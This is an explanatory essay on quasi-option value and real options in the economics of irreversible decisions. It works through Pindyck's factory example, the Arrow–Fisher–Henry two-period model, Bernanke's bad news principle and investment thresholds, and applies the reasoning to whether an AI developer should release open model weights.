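# Quasi-Option Value and the Economics of Delaying Irreversible Decisions

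## The choice between acting now and waiting to learn more

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use new information later, given that one has not yet acted. It matters most before an irreversible decision, one that nobody can undo, or can undo only by giving up nearly as much as was at stake. In the textbook case, a government that clears a forest for farmland this year cannot have the old forest back next year. If it waits, it can still clear the forest next year, when it may know more about what grows there. Economists have applied the reasoning to dams, factories, climate policy and genetically modified crops. It is also relevant to the newer question of whether an AI developer should publish a model in a form that nobody can recall.

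### The ordinary rule

Cost-benefit analysis, the usual method for judging public projects, adds up gains and losses in money. It accounts for risk using expected value, the average of the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-four chance of $100 has an expected value of $25. It accounts for time by discounting, which converts future money into its value today. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $110 next year is worth $100 now, because $100 in the bank would grow to $110.

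The net present value (NPV) of a project is the expected benefits minus the expected costs of acting now rather than never, with later sums discounted. At a 10% discount rate, a machine that costs $80 today and will bring in $110 next year has an NPV of $20. The NPV rule is to act if the NPV is positive, so a firm following it buys the machine.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this rule, as business schools usually teach it, is incorrect when a firm cannot undo an investment and could postpone it. As Traeger (2013) points out in *What's the Option?*, the rule treats the project as a now-or-never choice, but most projects could also go ahead later.

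Pindyck uses the example of a factory that costs $800, can be built instantly, and makes one widget a year for ever with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and then stay there. The expected price is therefore $100 in every year, and at 10 per cent interest, $100 a year for ever, starting today, is worth $1,100. Building now has an NPV of $300, so the firm builds under the NPV rule.

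Suppose the firm waits a year instead, giving up this year's widget. If the price rises, it pays $800 for a factory then worth $1,650, a gain of $850. If the price falls, the factory would be worth only $550, so the firm doesn't build. An even chance of gaining $850 has an expected value of $425, which is worth $386 today after a year's discounting. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, even though building now would make money on average.

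The advantage of waiting does not depend on fear of risk. Pindyck assumes that the firm cares only about average payoffs. He also shows that if the firm fixes next year's selling price on a futures market, building now is worth a certain $300, but waiting is still worth $386.

### What gives waiting its value

*Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, says that uncertainty, irreversibility, and learning from waiting must all be present for quasi-option value to arise. We can test this by removing these features from the factory example. The top row below is Pindyck's case, and each of the other rows changes one thing in it. Amounts are in today's money, rounded to the dollar.

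| Version of the example | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price goes to $150 or $50, and the firm sees it before choosing | $300 | $386 |
| Price stays at $100 for certain | $300 | $273 |
| Price goes to $150 or $50, but the firm must commit before seeing it | $300 | $273 |
| Price goes to $150 or $50, and the firm can resell the factory next year for the full $800 | $414 | $386 |
| Price goes to $120 or $80, and the firm sees it before choosing | $300 | $273 |

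If the price is certain, the firm learns nothing by waiting and loses money. It misses a widget worth $100 but saves $73 by keeping its $800 in the bank for a year, so it ends up $27 worse off. The loss is the same if the price is uncertain but the firm learns nothing more about it before building next year. The OECD chapter makes the general point that there is nothing to gain by delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A full refund also removes the reason to wait. If the firm can hand the factory back at no loss, it does best to build at once, collect this year's widget, and sell the factory if the price falls.

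In the last row, waiting is still a mistake even though uncertainty, irreversibility and learning are all present. At a price of $80 the factory would be worth $880 next year, more than it costs, so the firm would build whatever the news. Information is valuable to the firm only if it could change the firm's choice. People who call for delay "until we know more" often don't consider this, and it is fair to ask them which finding would change the decision and how likely that finding is.

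Waiting also makes sense only if it is still possible to act later. Pindyck mentions cases where a mineral lease is about to expire, or where a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The choice is then close to now or never, and the NPV rule is roughly right.

### How hard the choice is to undo

Most decisions are only partly reversible. Building a steel plant, in Pindyck's account, is nearly irreversible, because the owner could sell it only to another steel company, which would not pay much if demand for steel had fallen. Office equipment, cars and computers are easier to sell, but for well below their purchase price even when new. A firm that hires workers can later dismiss them, but it loses what it spent on hiring and training and may have to pay for the dismissals too. According to the OECD chapter, a cleared primary forest may be replaced by a secondary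 forest that looks much the same but has different ecological features.

The factory example shows how irreversible an investment must be for waiting to be the better choice. If the firm can resell the plant next year for part of what it paid, an offer below $550 makes no difference, because even at the low widget price the plant is worth $550 to its owner. Higher offers reduce the loss from a price fall, and at a resale price of $740 building now is as good as waiting. The firm therefore does better to wait if reselling would lose it more than $60 of its $800. It would take a $60 loss half the time, for an expected loss of $30 next year, or $27 today, which is what a year's delay costs.

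This helps with a disagreement recorded in a note to the OECD chapter. Some economists hold that uncertainty and learning matter and that irreversibility matters little. The arithmetic supports them in one sense, since a small cost of reversal is enough to make waiting worthwhile when delay costs little. But the cost of reversal cannot be zero, and it has to be larger when delay costs more. If this year's widget sold for $190 and nothing else changed, building now would be worth $390 and waiting $386, so waiting would not be worthwhile even if the decision were completely irreversible.

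### Two literatures and an older namesake

Economists reached these ideas by two routes. In environmental economics, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that a planner who expects to learn should require more than a positive NPV from an irreversible project. In finance, work on real options began to grow in the 1980s. It treats the opportunity to invest like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), an early paper, worked out the best time to invest when costs and benefits both fluctuate and found that the option value of waiting can be significant. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book brought the approach to a wide readership.

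The two literatures measure slightly different things. Quasi-option value, as Traeger sets it out, is the value of learning, assuming one waits. In the factory example it is about $114, because waiting is worth $386 with the news and $273 without it. Real option value, the $86, is the net gain from being free to act now or later rather than having to act now or never. Even when quasi-option value is large, a firm can do best to build today if delay costs enough.

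Neither figure is an extra benefit to enter in the accounts. The OECD chapter quotes the environmental economist A. Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who describe quasi-option value as a benefit of adopting a better way of deciding and say that someone who already compares the strategies correctly has no reason to calculate it. A firm that has worked out $386 and $300 can already choose between them, and adding the $86 difference to the $386 would count the same advantage twice.

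Quasi-option value and real option value are easily confused with an older "option value", which goes back to Weisbrod (1964). In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, he asked when society should subsidise things that private enterprise cannot provide at a profit. One reason might be that people will pay to keep something available, such as a park, although they may never use it. Later economists defined option value as the amount people would pay for this beyond their expected benefit. Say a family has an even chance of wanting to visit the park next year, and a visit would be worth $40 to them beyond the entrance fee. Their expected benefit is $20. If they would pay $23 today to be sure that the park stays open, the additional $3 is option value. It depends on how people feel about risk, and it can be negative. Quasi-option value and real option value depend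 instead on learning, and they arise even for a firm that is indifferent to risk.

### Publishing an AI model

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A developer that has just finished training a model can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release), let people use the model while it stays on the developer's computers (hosted access), or withhold it from the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other arrangements, including a hosted service that lets customers adapt the model to their needs and a release that includes the training data and code along with the weights.

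Hosted access is largely reversible. The developer can repair a fault for every user at once or close the service, though closing it does not undo what people have already done with the model. An open-weight release is almost impossible to reverse, like the factory in the earlier example if it had almost no resale value. GitHub and Hugging Face, which host model weights, can take a model down, and according to the safety report this is a real barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that developers who publish weights lose both control over users' actions and the ability to see them.

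Companies that disagree about open-weight models agree that releasing weights is irreversible. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign an open letter urging the US government not to restrict such models. In its own statement, Anthropic opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models, but one of its concerns was that nobody can withdraw weights after release. Thinking Machines, which had just published the weights of two models, also calls release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

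The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes weights as a matter of policy, announced rules on 3 December 2026 that require one approval to offer a model as a hosted service and another to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests that model without the hosted service's safeguards, because those safeguards run on the company's servers and are not included with the weights, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

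Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. The most capable models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and open weights let researchers and small firms build on them without that expense. People have adapted such models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and can run them on their own machines without sharing private data. Open weights also let more outside researchers look for flaws. In an open letter with other companies, Microsoft (2026) argued that open-weight models make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable. Hosted access provides some of these benefits, and total secrecy provides almost none. Withheld weights might also be stolen. The safety report reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but warned that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

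The argument for waiting rests on the same asymmetry as in the forest, since a developer that holds back a model can still publish it later but cannot undo publication. Thinking Machines, a company that wants openness, argues that a model too risky to publish today may become less so as defences improve, and that new evidence may then justify opening it. Its policy is to choose, at each stage, the most open option that the evidence supports. This is sensible, but it does not estimate the loss from a month's delay, so it gives no guidance on how much evidence is worth waiting for.

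A developer deciding on an open-weight release therefore has to ask what people lose while it waits, how likely it is to learn something that would change its mind, and how much harm it would then avoid. The factory's owner could get the answer from next year's price, but no such price exists for an AI model. Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, some of the evidence may emerge only once people use the model, and a rival may publish a similar one in the meantime. When is it worth waiting under these conditions?

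## The two-period model of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Economists first solved the problem of whether to delay an irreversible decision exactly for the simplest case, with one decision-maker, no rivals, and information that arrives whether or not anyone acts. Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper is about a proposal to develop a stretch of wild land, and Henry's is about a ring road around Paris.

### A wild valley and a ring road

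Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, responded to economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated chance quantities as certain. They showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Some of these costs are also permanent. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, compare preserving the geysers of Yellowstone National Park with using them for power generation. If Congress preserves them, a later Congress can still allow power generation. But if power companies draw off the hot water first, the underground pressure falls and the geysers stop permanently.

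The uncertainty in such cases is mostly about what the land is worth if left alone. Fisher and Krutilla describe a wild perennial relative of maize that was found in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico slated for development. A successful cross with farm maize could spare American farmers the cost of preparing the ground and sowing every year. They estimated the possible saving at around $4 billion a year but called the figure highly conjectural. Clearing the area a few years earlier would have destroyed the plant before anyone knew it existed.

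The Paris planners had to choose between preserving and destroying public forests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral. Henry called this the irreversibility effect and tried to assess its size.

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) restated the model behind both papers in simpler notation. In each of two periods, a planner chooses how much of a tract of land to develop, and development can't be reversed. The planner knows the benefits of development in the first period but not in the second. Benefits are proportional to area, so developing part of the tract is never better than the better of developing all of it or none. Before the second period, the planner may learn what the benefits will be, and this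 information doesn't depend on how much land has been developed. (If people learn only by developing, the result can change.) The planner maximizes expected benefits. The argument still holds for a risk-averse planner if benefits are measured in utility instead of money.

### Acting now, waiting, and waiting to learn

The same two-period model applies to releasing an AI model's weights. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and counts benefits and harms to everybody, not just to itself. Publishing the weights now yields 6 this period. Next period it yields a further 20 if things go well, with probability 0.7, or a loss of 30 if people turn out to be able to do serious harm with the model, with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented and already in today's values. By next period the developer will know which case it is in, whether or not it has published. If it waits and publishes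 next period, it misses the 6 but gets the 20 or the loss of 30. If it never publishes, it gets 0.

In Traeger's notation, x₁ is 1 if the developer publishes in the first period and 0 if it waits, and x₂ records the same choice for the second period. Publication is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1. Let θ be the unknown fact, here whether the model is harmful. The payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, and E is the expected value over θ.

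Publishing now is worth

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] = 6 + (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30) = 6 + 5 = 11.

If the developer waits and expects to learn, it will choose x₂ after it sees θ. It publishes after good news and not after bad news, so waiting is worth

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)] = 0 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14.

If it waits but learns nothing, it has to choose x₂ on averages alone. Publishing next period is then worth 5 on average and not publishing is worth 0, so

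Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)] = 0 + 5 = 5.

Never publishing is worth Vⁿ(0) = 0. The superscripts stand for learning, for the mere possibility of postponing, and for now or never.

The formulas for Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0) differ only in the order of two operations. With learning, the developer picks the best action in each case and then averages. Without it, the developer averages first and then picks one action for all cases. Quasi-option value is the difference:

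QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 14 − 5 = 9.

Quasi-option value cannot be negative. A developer that hears news can still follow the plan it would have followed without it, so the news cannot make it worse off on average. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Quasi-option value is positive whenever news that would change the plan has a positive probability. In the example, a developer without news would publish next period. Bad news, which has a probability of 0.3, would lead it not to publish and so avoid a loss of 30, which makes the quasi-option value 0.3 × 30 = 9.

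### Why averages lead to too many irreversible decisions

Once the developer has published, it has nothing left to choose, so learning cannot help it, and V(1) is 11 whether or not news is coming. News can raise the value of waiting, however, so the advantage of acting now over waiting is never larger, and is often smaller, for someone who expects to learn than for someone who ignores learning. Someone who ignores learning will therefore act now whenever that is the right choice, but will sometimes also act now when they should wait.

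In the example, a developer that follows the NPV rule compares 11 with 0 and publishes. A developer that considers postponing but still works with averages compares 11 with 5 and also publishes. The correct comparison is 11 with 14, so waiting is better by 3.

The mistake occurs whenever the probability of harm, q, is between 0.2 and 0.52. Publishing now is worth 6 + 20(1 − q) − 30q, which is positive when q is below 0.52, so a developer working with averages publishes at once. But waiting to learn is worth 20(1 − q), which is more than publishing now when q is above 0.2.

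If the chance is below 20 per cent, the developer should publish now, even though it can never take the weights back and would know more next period. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's warning, quoted by Fisher and Hanemann (1985) in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, that irreversibility is not in itself a reason to reject an action, but only reduces the benefits to be weighed against the costs.

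The size of the correction depends on the case. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimate it for the wild maize in a partly hypothetical calculation. They give preservation only a one-in-four chance of bringing any benefit and development a nine-in-ten chance, so the expected future benefits are $0.76 billion a year for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. Even so, option value comes to $0.33 billion. A planner who ignores learning would develop the land if that were even slightly more profitable than preservation in the first period, whereas a planner who expects to learn would develop it only if the first-period advantage were at least $0.33 billion.

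### A tax on acting too soon

Arrow and Fisher originally presented quasi-option value as a payment that would correct the decision of someone who ignores learning. They described a subsidy for preservation, but a tax on development has the same effect. If the developer in the example had to pay 9 to publish now, it would compare 11 − 9 = 2 with 5 and wait. Its estimate of the advantage of waiting, 3, would also be correct.

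A. Myrick Freeman objected in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in their 1985 paper that Freeman had confused it with the net gain from waiting. The net gain, which is 3 in the example, can be negative. If publishing now brought 10 this period instead of 6, publishing now would be worth 15 and waiting would be worth 1 less, but quasi-option value would still be 9.

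It is also a mistake to set quasi-option value directly against NPV. In the example NPV is V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 11, which is more than 9, so a developer might conclude that the value of learning is too small to justify the delay. But it would not lose all of the 11 by waiting. Of that sum, 5 is still there next period on average, and only the 6 is gone for good. Traeger calls the recoverable 5 the simple option value (SOV), which is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), and shows that acting now is best only if

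NPV > QOV + SOV.

Here 11 is less than 9 + 5, so the developer should wait. The difference of 3 is also the real option value as Dixit and Pindyck define it.

### Why only the bad news counts

Subtracting one side of the comparison from the other gives

Vˡ(0) − V(1) = 0.7 × 20 − (6 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30) = 0.3 × 30 − 6 = 3.

Waiting is better by 3 whatever the good outcome is worth. If the good outcome were worth 30 instead of 20, publishing now would be worth 18 and waiting 21. If it were worth 1,000, publishing now would be worth 697 and waiting 700.

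Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, named this the "bad news principle". His working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) uses a general model with many periods to derive the rule that one should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The size of the mistake is what the investor would then pay to get the lost option back. For the release, the cost of delay is 6, which is less than the expected mistake of 0.3 × 30 = 9.

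NPV is therefore a poor guide to timing. Bernanke points out that one can easily construct a project with a small NPV that a firm should start at once and another with an enormous NPV that it should postpone. The release with a good outcome worth 1,000 should be postponed. The opposite is true of a release that yields 2 now and then either 1 or a loss of 3, with equal chances. Its NPV is only 1, but the expected mistake is 1.5, less than the 2 the developer would forgo by waiting, so the developer should publish immediately.

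Bernanke wanted to explain why investment swings so sharply over the business cycle. His working paper and the published article of 1983 both argue that an event whose long-run meaning is unclear raises the returns to waiting, so firms hold off together. The working paper imagines a country that imports energy just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Nobody knows whether the cartel will last. Firms could build machines that save energy or machines that use a lot of it, and they can't convert one into the other. Investment can collapse even though, in every period, building machines seems a better use of funds than doing nothing.

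The principle holds because an investor who acts now and one who waits for good news both collect the profits that follow the good news. Those profits therefore cancel when the two choices are compared, as Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. By waiting, a firm gives up only the profits it would have earned before the good news, while it lowers the present value of the entry cost and avoids that cost entirely if the good news never comes. Maoz proves this for a firm that can never leave a market it has entered and whose profits move up or down one step at a time. He concludes that a price ceiling that would bind only when profits are above the level at which the firm should enter makes the project less valuable but doesn't change that level.

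The same principle applies to the factory from the previous section. If the high widget price were $200 instead of $150, building now would be worth $550 and waiting would be worth $636. Both figures are $250 higher than before, so the gap is still $86.

It is therefore not enough to argue for publishing a model now because its eventual benefits could be huge. Those benefits are a reason to publish at some point if the news is good, but a reason to publish this period only if waiting would lose some of them. Often it would, since a model that will be very useful next year is probably useful this year too. In the example, that would raise this period's benefit from 6, and once it reaches 9 there is no case for waiting.

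The cancellation fails if delay reduces the value of the good outcome. Suppose that by next period users have settled on other models, so a release that goes well is worth 15 to a developer that waited and 20 to one that published early. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, and publishing now, still worth 11, is better. If delay reduces the good outcome by the same proportion, a more valuable good outcome increases the advantage of publishing now. If the good outcome is worth 30 without delay and a quarter less with it, publishing now is better by 2.25.

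Discounting has the same effect when a project that starts later delivers everything later. In Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then yields a stream of benefits worth either 2 or nothing, with equal chances. Postponing the project by a period delays both the cost and the whole stream by a period. Waiting is then best however impatient the planner is. If the good stream is worth 4 instead of 2, waiting is best only if a benefit next period counts for more than two-thirds of the same benefit now. The good news matters here because a planner who waits receives the whole stream later.

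Bernanke's principle concerns the advantage of waiting over acting, but quasi-option value itself can depend on the good outcome. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.5. The average result next period is then a loss of 5, so a developer who had waited and received no news would not publish. Quasi-option value is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which comes entirely from the chance that good news changes the developer's mind. Raising the good outcome to 30 would raise quasi-option value to 15. The advantage of waiting over publishing now would be 0.5 × 30 − 6 = 9 in both cases, where 30 is the loss if harm occurs.

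### What the news itself is worth

Michael Hanemann showed that quasi-option value differs from the expected value of perfect information, an older measure in decision theory of how much better a person expects to do by learning the truth before deciding. The economist Jon Conrad had equated the two in 1980. Hanemann's *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989) treats the value of information as only a bound on quasi-option value.

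The value of information is the difference in value between the best choice with news and the best choice without it. In the example, the best choice with news is to wait, worth 14, and the best choice without news is to publish now, worth 11, so the value of information is 3. Quasi-option value is the difference news makes if the first choice is to wait in both cases, which is 14 − 5 = 9. The table varies only the benefit of publishing this period.

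| Benefit this period | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

In the top row the developer would wait whether or not it expected news, and the two measures agree. Graham-Tomasi's *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (1985) notes that Conrad's numerical example was of this kind, which is why Conrad found them equal. In the bottom row the developer publishes at once whatever it expects to learn, so the news is worth nothing to it, although quasi-option value is still 9. The only other combination would be someone who waits without news but acts at once when expecting it. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper rules this out because the prospect of news never makes waiting less attractive. Quasi-option value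 is therefore always at least as large as the value of information.

The difference matters when deciding how much to spend on information. Suppose a study could show by next period whether the model is harmful, and the developer would otherwise learn nothing. The developer should pay at most 3 for the study, because without it the developer could publish today and expect 11. If a law prevented it from publishing this period anyway, it should pay up to 9. A developer that was free to publish today but set its research budget equal to the quasi-option value would therefore spend three times what the study is worth to it. Fisher and Hanemann suggest estimating quasi-option value by asking planners what they would pay for such information if they did not develop now. The answers would be right only if the planners kept that assumption in mind.

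### When a planner can develop part of the land

So far the choice has been all or nothing because benefits were assumed to be proportional to the area. If the first plots are the best ones, a planner may want to develop some of the land now and preserve the rest.

Suppose a valley has the same numbers as the release, except that clearing a share d of it brings 12d − 6d² this period, so clearing all of it still brings 6. A planner who ignores learning clears everything now, because each further plot adds something this period and a positive amount on average next period. A planner who expects to learn also counts an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 = 9 per unit of cleared land, because bad news has a probability of 0.3 and would bring a loss of 30 per unit. That planner stops clearing when the gain this period from one more unit falls to 9, which happens at a quarter of the valley, where 12 − 12d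 = 9. Clearing a quarter and waiting with the rest is worth 14.375, compared with 14 for clearing nothing and 11 for clearing everything. Bernanke's working paper has a rule of the same form for divisible investments, which is to keep adding until the cost of waiting equals the expected regret on the last unit.

When the planner can develop part of the valley, the two definitions of quasi-option value give different numbers. The tax that would make the forgetful planner stop in the right place is 9 per unit of land cleared. The gain from learning, given the land already cleared, is 9 times the share that remains, or 6.75 once a quarter has been cleared. Both were 9 when the choice was all or nothing, so there was no need to distinguish them. According to Graham-Tomasi, Hanemann concluded that the concept is not well defined in this setting. Graham-Tomasi disagrees and proposes calling the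 charge on the last unit a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the gain in total benefits. That seems the better response, because regulators need the tax to set a fee, while planners need the total gain to choose between whole strategies.

Henry's conclusion is also less secure when a planner can choose any level of development. Hanemann showed that the prospect of learning then does not always reduce how much the planner should develop at first. Graham-Tomasi proves that it does if each additional unit of development adds less benefit than the one before and benefits take the same form in both periods. Under these conditions, a planner who ignores learning picks the level that is best for the first period alone. Developing more would lower first-period benefits and could not raise second-period benefits, because it would only leave fewer choices. A planner who expects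 to learn therefore never develops more than this, and develops less if some possible news would make them wish they had kept more land undeveloped.

Fisher and Krutilla get the same result by dividing a large area into plots, each with its own proportional benefits, and applying the all-or-nothing test to one plot after another. They have to assume that the benefits of developing one plot don't depend on what happens to the others, which they admit is less plausible than their other assumptions. The argument would fail for an animal that needs the whole valley. It would also fail for published weights, because a developer that gives them to a few thousand people can't stop those people from passing them on to everyone else.

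## Real options and the threshold for investing

In the two-period model, new information arrives once and resolves the uncertainty. But the price of copper never stops changing, so a company that owns a copper deposit would never dig if it waited for certainty. The company needs to know how far a project's value must exceed its cost before investing is better than waiting, and economists found an answer in the theory of financial options.

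### The chance to invest as a call option

The holder of a call option can buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The holder uses the option only if the share rises above that price, and otherwise loses only what the option cost. Pindyck explains that a firm that can invest in a project has a similar right, in which the project corresponds to the share and the cost of the project to the exercise price. Firms get such rights from patents, from land and minerals they own, and from know-how or a reputation that their competitors lack. Investing uses up the right, so the project must be worth at least its direct cost plus the value of that right.

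The widget factory from the first section cost $800 and was worth $1,100, and the right to build it next year was worth $386. Building now gives up that right, which brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the factory is worth. Pindyck also calculates that the firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, the cost at which building now and waiting are both worth $458. So the factory must be worth about 1.7 times its cost before the firm should stop waiting.

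Traders price a financial option by combining it with other assets so that the risks cancel, and the same method works here. Suppose the firm sells 8.5 widgets short, meaning that it sells borrowed widgets and has to buy them back next year. If the price rises to $150, the right to build is worth $850 and buying back the widgets costs $1,275. If the price falls to $50, the right is worth nothing and buying back the widgets costs $425. The firm is $425 down in both cases, so the combination carries no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate. Pindyck shows that it earns that rate only if the right to build is worth $386 today, the same figure as before. The method requires a traded asset whose price moves with the value of the project. For a new kind of product there may be no such asset, and the firm then has to choose its own discount rate without a theory that determines the correct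 one.

### A project whose value never stops moving

The factory's price changes only once, but *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) models a project whose value fluctuates continuously. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book develops the same model at length.

A firm can pay a cost I at any moment and receive a project worth V. The cost is sunk, so the firm can't get it back. The opportunity never expires, and no rival can take it. The firm always knows what the project is worth today but not what it will be worth tomorrow. V follows what mathematicians call geometric Brownian motion:

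dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Over a short time dt, V changes by an expected percentage, α dt, plus a random percentage, σ dz, where dz has an average of zero. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes, and is about 20 per cent for the stock market.

The cost of waiting depends on the payout rate, δ, which is the return investors require from the project minus the rate at which they expect V to grow. Pindyck compares it to the rent on an apartment building. The owner gets the rent and any rise in the building's price, while someone with only the right to buy the building benefits from the rise but doesn't get the rent.

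Because the opportunity never expires, a firm facing a given V is in the same position today as in ten years' time. The best rule is therefore to invest when V first reaches some fixed level, the investment threshold. A high threshold brings a larger profit, but the firm may wait a long time for it or never get it. McDonald and Siegel showed that the present value of $1 to be paid when the project's value first reaches a level C is (V/C)ᵇ, where b is a number greater than 1 that depends on the interest rate, the payout rate and the volatility. The rule "invest when the value reaches C" is therefore worth

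(C − I)(V/C)ᵇ.

If the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent, b is 2. The table uses these values for a project that costs $100 and is currently worth $100.

| Invest when the project is worth | Profit at that point | Present value of $1 paid then | Value of the rule today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $150 | $50 | $0.44 | $22 |
| $200 | $100 | $0.25 | $25 |
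| $300 | $200 | $0.11 | $22 |
| $400 | $300 | $0.06 | $19 |

The best threshold is $200, twice the cost. If investors are indifferent to risk and the interest and payout rates are equal, they expect no growth in V, so the project has only an even chance of ever doubling in value. Half of the firms that follow the best rule from this starting point will therefore never invest.

In general, the threshold with the highest value is

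V∗ = I × b/(b − 1),

where

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

and r is the interest rate. With r = δ = 0.04 and σ = 0.2, σ² is also 0.04, so b = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2 and V∗ = 2I. At 40 per cent volatility b falls to about 1.37, and the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

### Why the option curve must meet the payoff smoothly

Pindyck reaches the same formula by the method that traders use. Let F(V) be the value of the right to invest. Combining the right with a short position in the project removes the risk, and the combination must then earn the interest rate. This gives an equation for F,

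½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0,

where F′ is the slope of F, or how much the right gains when the project gains a dollar, and F″ is the rate at which that slope changes. A project worth nothing stays worth nothing, so F(0) = 0, and the solution then has the form F = aVᵇ. Two conditions at the threshold fix the constant a and the threshold itself.

Value matching requires F(V∗) = V∗ − I. At the threshold V∗, the firm exchanges its option to invest for the project, so the option must be worth the project's value minus the investment cost.

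Smooth pasting requires F′(V∗) = 1. At the threshold, another dollar of project value must add a dollar to the value of the right, just as it would if the firm had already invested. If the firm invests in the $100 project when its value reaches $150, it makes a profit of $50. If it instead waits for the value to move by a dollar, which takes only hours at this volatility, it will either invest at $151 for a profit of $51 or hold a right worth $49.34 at $149. The average is $50.17, so waiting is better and $150 is too low. If the firm plans to invest at $300, its right is worth $198.67 when the project is worth $299, but investing immediately would earn $199, so $300 is too high. Neither problem arises at $200, because the value of the right and the profit from investing have equal slopes there.

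The solution also shows how much the firm loses by investing too soon. Under the best rule, the right to invest is worth $25 when the project is worth $100, $56.25 when it is worth $150 and $81 when it is worth $180. Investing at once would bring $0, $50 and $80. The difference is the real option value. A firm that invests at $180 instead of $200 gives up $1, while one that follows the NPV rule and invests as soon as the project covers its cost gives up $25. The firm therefore needs to know that the threshold is well above cost, but not exactly where it is.

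### What moves the threshold

The table changes the parameters of the base case in the top row.

| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | b | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 × cost |
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 × cost |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 × cost |
| 4% | 2% | 20% | 1.41 | 3.41 × cost |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 × cost |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.78 × cost |
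| 8% | 8% | 20% | 2.56 | 1.64 × cost |

Higher volatility raises the threshold because a firm that hasn't invested gains from large rises in the project's value, while a large fall hurts it no more than a small one. Volatility also makes the right to invest more valuable, so a firm can become more valuable while investing less. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them in the mid-1980s, when the oil price fell and became harder to predict. If investors are risk-averse and the project tends to rise and fall with the stock market, greater volatility also makes them demand a higher return. McDonald and Siegel found that this can be enough to make the right to invest less valuable.

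A higher payout rate shortens the wait because the firm misses more income for each month it delays. For a given required return, it also means that V grows more slowly, so the firm gains less by investing later. If the payout rate were zero, the whole return would come from growth in V, which the firm captures without investing, so it would wait forever. If the payout rate were extremely high, the choice would be close to now or never, and the threshold would fall close to the cost, as in the NPV rule.

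A higher interest rate can raise or lower the threshold. When Pindyck raises the rate and holds the payout rate fixed, the threshold rises because the present value of paying I later falls. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the growth rate of V fixed. A higher interest rate then increases the payout rate by the same amount, as in the bottom row, and the threshold falls. The formula is the same in both cases, so the direction depends on whether the project's growth rate rises with the interest rate.

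Some of the waiting in this model is due to growth in the project's value rather than uncertainty. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* states that the NPV rule is correct when volatility is zero, but that holds only if the value isn't growing. Suppose V is certain to grow by 2 per cent a year and the interest rate is 4 per cent. The firm should wait until V is twice the cost, because until then the interest it saves by not paying I exceeds the income it gives up. In the row with a 2 per cent payout rate, uncertainty therefore accounts only for the rise in the threshold from 2 to 3.41.

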